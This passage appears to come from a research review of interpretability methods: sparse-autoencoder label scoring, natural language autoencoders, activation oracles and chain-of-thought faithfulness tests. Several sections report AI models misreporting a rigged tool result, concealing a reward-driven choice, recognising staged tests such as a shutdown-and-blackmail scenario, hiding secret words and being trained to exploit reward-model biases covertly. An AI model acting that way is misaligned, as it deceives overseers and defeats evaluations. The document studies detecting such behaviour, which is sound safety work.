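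A feature can also have a clear theme but fail to activate on much of the text that fits it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to those that activate it. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating excerpts and had it write ten similar texts. They estimated sensitivity as the share of these new texts that activated the feature. GPT-4.1-mini was not given the feature's label, so a badly worded label could not lower the result.

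They applied this to an SAE with a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features they tested had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half the new texts or fewer, and 23 of those on a fifth or fewer. To check whether poorly generated texts caused these low rates, the researchers showed people 62 texts that had not activated their feature, next to excerpts that had. The raters judged 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the excerpts, compared with 83% for texts that did activate the feature.

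One known cause is feature absorption. An SAE's training rewards it for using few features at once, so a mathematics feature may not activate on algebra if a more specific algebra feature is already active. The label "mathematics" then describes the examples correctly but is too broad. The 82 features are only 6% of the well-scored group, but that figure excludes most of the features Tian and colleagues sampled. They could test only 2,061 of 10,000, because the others were too rare or did not activate on their own excerpts once these were shortened. They also found that average sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider, and widening an SAE is the usual way to get more specific features.

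A label can also be accurate without identifying its feature. McCann reanalysed 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that researchers had labelled by hand for an earlier project. They had used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone applied to 101 features. If $n_a$ features out of $N$ have the label $a$, the average uncertainty that remains after reading a label is

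$$\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a$$

Picking out one of 722 features takes 9.5 bits of information. The labels provide 6.65 bits on average, and the remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to guessing among about seven features.

Detection checks a label against only one feature's activations, so it cannot show whether the label would fit another feature equally well. McCann proposes a discrimination score to test this. The method pairs each feature with the others whose activity is most similar, then collects texts that activate only one feature of a pair. A judge model reads the label and picks the text that should activate the labelled feature. If the label "plural nouns" fits both features, the judge can only guess and the score is about 0.5. McCann has not run this test, and estimates that it would cost about 32 times as much as ordinary detection. Another proposal, dividing the detection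 score by the number of features with the same label, needs no new model calls but would be easy to evade by rewording the label.

The 82% figure probably doesn't apply to SAE features in general. Many of the 722 features concern grammatical number, so their labels are likely to repeat. McCann expects machine-written labels to repeat even more often, but has no data on them. Some labels may also repeat because the model represents the same concept in several layers. Other labels leave out details the researchers knew. For example, the researchers noted that some of the "plural nouns" features are active in algebra or in scientific writing, which a longer label could have included.

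### How much of a score comes from the test

If label scores measure something about features, the same feature should get roughly the same score when an arbitrary detail of the test changes. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports how often this happens for simulation, detection, fuzzing and a fourth score called purity, which measures whether high activations are exclusive to the labelled concept. The researchers used SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with a target of about 250 features per experiment. They varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the label, one at a time. Their main measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient:

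$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance in scores between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in one feature's score across repetitions. An ICC of 1 means each feature's score is the same in every repetition, and an ICC near 0 means the differences between features are indistinguishable from noise.

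When the examples were redrawn at random, the ICC for simulation was slightly below zero on both models, and for detection it was 0.18 and 0.07. The top ten features by simulation score on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as chance would predict. Average scores over all features stayed fairly stable, so they would not reveal the problem. On Pythia, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores and the type of SAE for less than 7%, even though researchers often use such scores to decide which type is better.

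Simulation scores were much steadier when only the wording of the label changed, with ICCs of 0.86 and 0.93, so they do respond to a label's meaning. Fuzzing did poorly, with ICCs of 0.24 and 0.27, although it agreed best with human ratings in the comparison by Paulo and colleagues.

Some of the instability may be harmless, since a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia than on GitHub. But the researchers found similar instability between two corpora of general text. The ICC can also be low because the features in a sample hardly differ in quality, so a little noise can reorder them. The study used a single scoring model and one layer per model, so the percentages may not hold for other pipelines. The researchers propose repeating the evaluation with several random draws and distrusting comparisons if the ICC is below 0.5 or the top features overlap less than twice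 as much as expected by chance. A score that passes these checks is repeatable but may still not measure what it is meant to.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows that high accuracy on fuzzing was possible without reading the labels. It examines results for 500 random GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and their labels. Neuronpedia had cut its activating passages to 17 tokens around the point of highest activation, which was the ninth token in 91% of them. The tokens marked for the scoring model to judge almost always included the ninth token in activating passages, and almost never did in the others. A rule that answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of passage) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had done the scoring.

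The site does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version of the code was used. If the marks in non-activating passages were instead in random positions, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be statistically significant. A different rule, which only counts the marks, scores 0.969 regardless of their positions.

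Other pipelines also have giveaways. The current version of Delphi always marks the same position in non-activating passages, so a rule based on that position can score 0.978. In the data OpenAI released with its neuron labels, each neuron's five strongest excerpts come first. Predicting activity throughout those five and none in the rest gives an average correlation of 0.227 across 400 neurons, while GPT-4's simulations from the labels reach 0.160. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the excerpts, so it could not have used this shortcut. The comparison shows that a predictor can outscore GPT-4's simulations on this benchmark by knowing which excerpts are active, without knowing which tokens are.

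It is less clear whether language models exploit such cues. The scoring models rarely made the same mistakes as the ninth-token rule, but each model had only 16 fuzzing passages where the rule gives the wrong answer. Chen also tested whether the cues change which features score highest. A commercial scoring model, Jev, simulated 49 features on the centred passages and on passages cut at random points. Its average score fell from 0.478 on the centred passages to 0.331 on the randomly cut ones, but the features ranked similarly in both, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Published scores may therefore be too high even where published rankings are roughly right.

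Cutting passages at random points removes the position cue. For fuzzing, the marks in both kinds of passage should follow the same distribution. If $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the distributions of marks in activating and non-activating passages, no rule that sees only the marks can have a balanced accuracy above

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)\bigr)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Identical distributions would hold such a rule to 0.5. Chen derived this repair but has not built the test set.

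Any project could now add a control that shuffles the labels between features. On the randomly cut passages, Jev's score fell from 0.331 with the right labels to 0.013 with shuffled ones, and the score of an open 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 0.194 to 0.019. So the labels contain information about when features are active, and a fair test can detect it.

### Bad labels and bad features

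A label may score low because the explainer missed a pattern or because the feature has none. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool to help people tell which. It shows each feature's activating text alongside labels from three explainers and three scores for each label. Three interpretability researchers used it to sort the 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Each made between 138 and 168 judgements by hand, and a classifier extended them to the remaining features.

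All three ended up with about half the features well explained (45% to 51%). They classed another 43% to 46% as "noisy activation", meaning that the activating texts had no coherent pattern. The explainers had missed a pattern in only 5% to 9%. If this is right, better explainers would fix few of the failures, and most of the effort should go into improving the SAEs.

An expert could see one of the rarer failures only by comparing two features. The first was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state". The second was active only on "state". Both features could have faithful labels without either label showing that the SAE had split the pattern at an arbitrary point.

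The evidence for these percentages is weak. Kim and colleagues compared the classifications with a reference set of 233 features, which one of them had labelled with help from a language model. Agreement, measured by F1 averaged over the categories, was 0.60 to 0.65 for the experts' own judgements but 0.23 to 0.29 for those the classifier added. The claim that noisy features outnumber explainer failures has better support, because it also holds among the experts' own judgements, by 61 to 20. However, the features the experts judged were not a random sample, since the tool recommended which ones to inspect. Some of the features called noisy may also not deserve the label, because the experts saw only text that activated each feature. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that features best understood through their effect on the output might need a category of their own.

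Human review caught failures that the scores missed. When Kim and colleagues sorted features by score thresholds alone, they classed 58% of the noisy features in the reference set as well explained. The experts' classifications, including those added by the classifier, identified 67% to 87% of the noisy features, while the thresholds identified 10%.

### Label scores and steering

Many researchers want labels so that they can steer a model, for example by amplifying a feature labelled "cake" to make it write about cake. Steering adds the feature's direction $v_f$ to the residual stream $x$ as the model writes:

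$$x' = x + \alpha \, m_f \, v_f$$

where $m_f$ sets the scale, for instance as the feature's maximum activation, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. This should work better with features that people can interpret, if label scores measure what they appear to.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE's labels using a form of detection and averaged the results. To measure steering, they had a judge model give the steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so text that expresses the concept but ignores the instruction scores zero.

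SAEs with better label scores tended to steer better, but the correlation was weak. Kendall's $\tau$, which compares the two rankings over every pair of SAEs, was 0.30. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the better label score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs ($\tau$ = 0.54) and absent among the least sparse.

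Wang and colleagues then amplified each feature, measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, and kept the features that caused a large change in either direction. With these features, steering scores at least doubled on all three models, though the best was only 0.399 out of 2. How much an SAE gained from this selection was almost unrelated to its label score ($\tau$ = −0.07).

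Wang and colleagues' data do not quite support their conclusion that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer most effectively. They measured the gain as a percentage of each SAE's original steering score, so an SAE that already steered well had less room to improve, and SAEs with better label scores could still steer better after selection. The study also compares whole SAEs, so it does not show whether, within one SAE, features with high-scoring labels are better for steering than those with low-scoring labels.

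## Models trained to put activations into words

A label describes one neuron or feature across many texts, but someone investigating a single odd answer needs a description of everything the model represented at one moment. An SAE provides a list of active features with their labels, which can only combine concepts in its dictionary. An activation verbalizer writes free text about the whole activation vector, so it could write that a user's English suggests a Russian speaker, even if no single feature represents that idea.

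This freedom makes the text harder to check. Researchers can test a label on new passages, but a description of one vector implies nothing about other passages, so they have had to find other tests. Much of the disagreement about verbalizers is over what those tests measure.

### Asking questions about an activation

The first methods needed no training. Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) and SelfIE (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) copy the activation at the last token of an input into a second run of a model, whose prompt might read "The name of the city is". The model then completes the sentence using the inserted activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that Patchscopes usually gets one attempt per layer of the second model, and counts as correct if any attempt contains the answer.

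Also in 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about activations, and trained a model to do it. Their training conversations came with hidden instructions, such as to talk like a pirate. The verbalizer received activations from the conversation and a question about the assistant's behaviour, and the correct answer came from the hidden instructions.

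Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened this training to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a review is positive, and a task that needs no human answers, predicting the tokens just before or after the ones that produced the activations. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it reads. Its prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation $v_i$, and at an early layer the researchers add the activation to the oracle's own vector $h_i$ at that position:

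$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\| \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

The scaling gives every inserted activation the same length as the vector it joins, so activations from different layers can go in without adjustment.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to keep secrets. One group, the Taboo models, give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original model, before fine-tuning. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, however, having the model complete a user message beginning "The secret is" worked better than looking inside it.

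Oracles often answer confidently when they are wrong, because their training never rewards them for expressing doubt. The question can also suggest the answer. For example, an oracle asked whether a model has inferred that its user is Russian can answer yes because the idea is plausible, regardless of what the activation contains.

### Natural language autoencoders

Supervised training also limits oracles to questions whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, removed this limit in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They judged each description by whether another model could recover the activation from it. Chalnev, an independent researcher, arrived at nearly the same method at about the same time.

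A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, both starting as copies of the target model whose activations they handle. The activation verbalizer (AV) receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation $h$ in place of one token's usual vector. It writes an explanation $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The activation reconstructor (AR) sees only this text. It keeps the target model's layers up to the one that $h$ came from, and a final linear step turns its last vector into an estimate of $h$. Training minimises the reconstruction loss

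$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2$$

averaged over activations from a large body of text and over the explanations that the AV writes for them.

At first the AV writes nonsense, because it has never received a mid-network activation in place of a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut text snippets off at random points and prompt Claude Opus 4.5 to write a short summary of each, including the features a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The AV learns to produce the summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the AR learns to produce the activation from the summary. The AV therefore first learns from Opus's guesses about another model's thoughts, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

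The next stage trains the AV with reinforcement learning. For each activation, the AV writes several explanations, the AR reconstructs the activation from each, and the explanations with the smallest reconstruction errors earn the highest reward. A penalty discourages the AV from drifting far from how it wrote before this stage. At the same time, the AR learns by ordinary regression to reconstruct activations from the AV's current explanations.

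Progress is measured by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where $\bar h$ is the mean activation:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

FVE is 0 for an AR that ignores the text and always returns the mean, and 1 for a perfect AR. It is about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training, so the finished NLAs leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. Raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 for Google's Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

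### Reconstruction does not require truth

The explanation affects the loss only through the AR's reconstruction. Suppose the AV wrote "Polish" for every activation about Russian and "Russian" for every activation about Polish. An AR trained on these explanations would learn the swap and reconstruct the activations just as well, but the explanations would mislead readers. The text doesn't have to be readable either. In some early runs without the warm start, it became garbled even as FVE rose.

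Šekrst and Geld make the general objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that reconstruction only tests whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation. A text can pass this test while describing the activation wrongly, just as a library's shelf mark can identify a book without describing its contents. Chalnev's results illustrate the difference between identifying and describing. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), his explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear classifiers trained on the same activations classified them better. Chalnev took the 95.7% mostly as confirmation that the training loop worked.

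Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code between the AV and AR. If the information were hidden in word choice or order, rewriting the text should destroy it. But FVE dropped only slightly when they paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French. This makes an arbitrary code unlikely, but a consistent mistake like the Polish–Russian swap would survive translation, so whether the explanations are true has to be checked some other way.

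### What the explanations revealed about Claude

The most convincing case involves a bug in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the explanations mentioned Russian before the user had written anything obviously Russian. The word "vodka" came later, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". They suspected that the training data included examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language, and they later found such examples. The explanations had therefore led to a correct prediction about something outside the NLA.

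In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later relied on that number. Attribution graphs, which estimate how SAE features influence an output, supported this. A feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model read the question, and it influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive. The graphs don't test that conclusion, which rests on the explanations alone.

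In two experiments, researchers intervened on the model by editing explanations. In the first, Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose opening line ended in "grab it". It normally rhymed this with "rabbit", and the explanation at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran both versions through the AR. They steered the model at that token along the difference between the two reconstructions, $\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edit}}) - \mathrm{AR}(z)$. With strong enough steering, the model stopped writing "rabbit". About half the attempts worked, most often ending in "mouse" or "house", though some of the lines were odd ("that of a mouse in a house of a cat"). Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

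Adding a direction built from the word "mouse" might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse". The second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation) contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the explanation at the end of the formula so that even numbers were penalised, then added the resulting direction at that one token. Odd answers became much more common, and a random direction had less effect. The edit didn't name any number, so it must have worked through something like the meaning of "penalised". But the original behaviour is fragile and did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

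Both experiments show that the AR can turn an edited sentence into a direction the model responds to. They are weaker evidence that the AV read the original activation correctly, because editing a sentence written by a person might have worked too.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

Developers test models in staged scenarios, and a model that recognises the staging may behave better than it would in real use. To detect this, Anthropic had mostly relied on models mentioning their suspicion. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him in one transcript, and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but an explanation of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

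To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts and had a grading model read the explanation for each token. If any of the 50 explanations indicated awareness of a test, the transcript counted as aware. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never expressed suspicion in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, and less than 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.

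The rule is sensitive to small errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand, independently each time, it would flag $1 - 0.999^{50}$, or about 5%, of transcripts with no awareness. In practice it flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both conversations about designing evaluations. The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test it was lower than the rate at which the model voiced its suspicion, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the percentages only for comparisons.

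They also checked whether measured awareness changes when the model's awareness should. It fell or stayed level when they rewrote prompts to look more realistic, for instance by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone in a lab. But this changes the text, so a verbalizer that only recognised exam questions would show the same drop. In a better check, they added a direction for "this is a test" to the model's activations or subtracted it. Measured awareness rose when they added the direction and fell when they subtracted it, even on evaluations where the model wrote nothing about being tested. The NLA can therefore report such a representation when it is present. It remains uncertain whether each unprompted report is correct, because there is no independent record of what the model represented.

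NLAs also helped in a staged audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model had learned from a fictional study about supposed biases in the models that score AI responses, and it was trained to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. According to Anthropic, an auditing agent without access to the training data found this root cause in 12% to 15% of runs with an NLA, and in fewer than 3% with other tools.

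### When the explanations are wrong

NLA explanations often contain confabulations. The NLA's explanation for the carrot couplet quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that was not in the input. To study these errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller Claude model split explanations into claims and check each one against the text.

Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA correctly identified the subject but also named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Most false claims were similarly related to the text. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true than claims that appeared once. The researchers read for recurring themes and give little weight to a single detail.

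On average, deleting a true claim from an explanation worsened the AR's reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy for judging individual claims in a single explanation.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with more training, although training might be expected to remove them if they contribute less to reconstruction. All these findings concern claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. Auditors mostly want claims about what the model was inferring or planning, and nobody has measured how often those are false.

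### Reading the model or reading its input

An activation contains a lot of information about the text that produced it. A verbalizer could therefore recover that text and comment on it without describing what the target model did with it. In a paper first released in September 2025, Li and colleagues tested whether verbalizers convey privileged information, which is available from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs.

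They began with a benchmark from earlier verbalizer papers, with questions about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the same question and the original input as text, with no activations. The scores are average accuracies over six kinds of fact.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
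| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Reading activations gave no advantage over reading the text, so success on this benchmark provides little information about the target model. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from Llama's activations. Answering from the reconstructed text worked about as well as using the LatentQA verbalizer for most kinds of fact.

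For a stricter test, the researchers fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people. The verbalizer had never seen these biographies, so it could learn the facts only from the target. When the invented facts fitted the names, so that a person's name suggested their country, the LatentQA verbalizer got the country right 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. With made-up countries, foods and games, it got nothing right. The 72% apparently came from the verbalizer's own associations with names.

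They also reversed the test, teaching the made-up facts to the verbalizer instead of the target. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, but the LatentQA version gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some were probably lucky guesses, since each attribute had only about ten possible values.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test of shuffled facts with their more broadly trained oracles. Accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained model to about 14% on open models, and reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. These oracles had not been trained on the facts either, so they were extracting at least some knowledge from the target. But the fine-tuned open models answered the same questions correctly more than 80% of the time when asked directly, so the oracles recovered only a fraction of that knowledge.

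Two later results also count against the idea that NLAs only recover the input. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did arithmetic on activations, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". No input text produced the resulting vector. At the most informative token position, the verbalizations included the expected word (here, "queen") 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. For analogies where verbalizations of the added word's activation alone never included the expected word, it still appeared 77% to 82% of the time.

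The other result comes from Bazzani and Mossing (2026). In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, they applied Li and colleagues' text-only comparison to an NLA for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. They asked the model to guess a blogger's age, the period of a prose excerpt or an essay writer's native language. With almost all 32 wordings of the question, it guessed more accurately from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the text itself. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so the clues were in the text. But Qwen had picked up more from the text than it could report when asked.

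Verbalizers can therefore convey information about the target, but a given sentence might still come from the activation, the recovered text or the verbalizer's own knowledge. In the staged audit, the NLA started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained the fictional study and it could have mentioned the study without finding it in the activation. This hardly matters for the auditor, whose task was to discover the study's influence on the model, but it matters a great deal for a claim about what the model represented at a particular token.

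### Oracles that miss what they were trained on

A verbalizer can also fail to report something that is present. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on activations from the model under suspicion can make the oracle worse at finding that model's secret.

They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B on the Taboo task, each with one of five secret words, and trained an oracle on each copy's activations. For copies trained only on Taboo data to give helpful hints, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret word named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a copy with the same secret word only 35%. An oracle trained on the "leaf" copy was bad at reporting "leaf" but could still report "moon", even from a copy that was hiding both words. The differences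 between oracles were smaller for copies that had learned to refuse outright.

The information still reached the oracle, since a linear classifier could identify the secret from the oracle's late-layer activations while the oracle gave a different answer. Undoing the fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 partly restored the missing word. Plausibly, the oracle learns to ignore the signal because it is present in every training example and so never helps to distinguish one answer from another. The experiments cover five words and one small model. If the effect is general, an oracle's failure to mention a hidden goal would be poor evidence that the goal is absent, particularly if the oracle was trained on the suspect model.

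Training the verbalizer on the original model and reusing it on later versions might avoid this. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that NLAs transfer to lightly fine-tuned versions of the model they were trained on. Reconstruction got noticeably worse only for the largest of the four models tested. The researchers also gave the NLA the difference between a Taboo model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the secret word for most Taboo models.

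### Longer training and attempted repairs

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether better reconstruction makes an NLA more useful to auditors. They trained 12 NLAs for 500 rounds of reinforcement learning and scored them throughout. Every score improved sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, and the NLAs kept getting better at revealing Taboo words and naming concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. But they got worse at identifying the period of a text and at naming a plausible method behind a maths answer that the model gave without written working. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that help the AR more may replace details useful to an auditor.

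An explanation may help the AR by repeating the input. An NLA given activations from 12 consecutive tokens wrote explanations that copied runs of 11 tokens from the text on average, compared with about 3 for the standard version. An AR given only the last 12 tokens of the input, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the 12-token NLA. A text can therefore achieve much of a good reconstruction score without describing the model's processing.

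The scores for guessing a blogger's age and for judging whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer barely moved after the first 100 rounds. The second task depends on what the model would have done without the hint, and the activation may not contain that information. This would fit a separate finding that NLAs don't improve on the transcript alone when predicting the effect of prompt edits.

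Bazzani and Mossing tried several ways to improve the standard NLA. It uses activations from one layer, but some Taboo words were easier to recover from earlier layers, so they gave the AV activations from 28 layers. They also added a weighted average of activations from earlier tokens. In a short final training phase, they had Claude Opus 4.8 reward claims that matched the text or its likely continuations and penalise claims that did not. The combined version beat the standard NLA on most evaluations. The final phase made claims about the text substantially more accurate, though the NLA became less sensitive to injected concepts.

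The reward for accuracy had to be brief, because when the researchers applied it throughout training, the AV learned to avoid errors by being vague. For an announcement about Korean classes at Cornell, the standard NLA named two wrong universities, while the one trained for accuracy throughout wrote of a "likely university setting". The judge also ignored claims it couldn't check, including any about the model's inner state, so the reward doesn't directly train the AV to be accurate in the claims that auditors most need to trust.

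*Train the Model, Not the Reader* assesses each claim separately and compares reconstructions by the AR trained alongside the AV with those by an independent AR. An explanation that relied on the Polish–Russian swap should score worse with the independent AR, which would not have learned the swap.

Writing hundreds of tokens about every activation in a long transcript is impractical, so Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations over a stretch of tokens and described the average. This worked well for detecting invented facts, because signs of invention appeared throughout the made-up passage. It worked badly for Taboo words, which showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply and faded as the stretch grew longer.

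## Testing reasoning by altering the reasoning text

Chain-of-thought is easier to intervene on than an activation, because it is ordinary text that the model takes as input when it answers. A researcher can edit the text, have the model answer again and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed four such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used an assistant with 175 billion parameters, which answered multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks after about four sentences of reasoning. Later researchers have borrowed, criticised and tried to replace these tests.

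### Four ways to alter the text

Two of the tests check for post-hoc reasoning, which the model writes when its answer is already settled. In early answering, the researchers give the model none of its reasoning, then the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, and have it answer each time. If it gives the same answer as it does with the full reasoning, the missing sentences didn't change the answer, which counts against faithfulness.

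In the "adding mistakes" test, another model rewrites one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error, and the tested model continues from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the model had to find the share of the population that own at least four. It originally multiplied the two percentages and answered 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%, so it was evidently using the text. If it had still answered 7.2%, that would have been a sign of post-hoc reasoning.

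A long chain-of-thought might help a model regardless of its content, because the model does some computation at every token and so does more before it answers. To test this, Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with filler tokens, which were rows of dots up to the length of the longest chain-of-thought. Better accuracy with the dots would count against faithfulness, since the model would be doing useful computation that its text does not reveal.

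Paraphrasing tests whether the model encodes hidden information in its wording or punctuation. A second model, which is not given the question, rewords the beginning of the reasoning, and the tested model continues from the new version. Here a drop in accuracy would count against faithfulness, because only the wording has changed.

The results supported neither of these last two worries. The dots did not improve accuracy on any task, and paraphrased reasoning led to roughly the same accuracy as the original. Later researchers also use filler to check whether an answer depends on the reasoning at all. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole reasoning text with a single ellipsis. It counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes, even where tests with planted hints had classed it as unfaithful.

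### Computing the area over the curve

Lanham and colleagues summarised early answering and adding mistakes with a score called the area over the curve (AOC). For early answering, let $m(f)$ be the share of answers that match the final one when the model sees only the first fraction $f$ of its reasoning. Then

$$\text{AOC} = 1 - \int_0^1 m(f)\,df$$

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions, writing four sentences of reasoning for each, and researchers cut every text at the same points.

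| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that match the final answer | 50 | 60 | 70 | 90 | 100 |

If straight lines join the points, the area under each quarter of the curve is its width times the average of its two ends:

$$0.25 \times (0.55 + 0.65 + 0.80 + 0.95) = 0.7375$$

The AOC is therefore about 0.26. When texts differ in length, the task's score is the average of the AOCs for each length, weighted by how common that length is.

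An AOC of 0 means the model gave its final answer at every cut. The score cannot reach 1 because some early answers match the final answer by chance. If the model guessed among five options until it read the last of four sentences, 20% of its early answers would match and the AOC would be 0.70.

### The findings of 2023

| Task | AOC, early answering | AOC, adding mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
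|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

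The model relied heavily on its reasoning for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions. Reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on each of the three science benchmarks. The model's reliance on its reasoning had little relation to how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, for instance, reasoning often changed the answer but barely affected accuracy.

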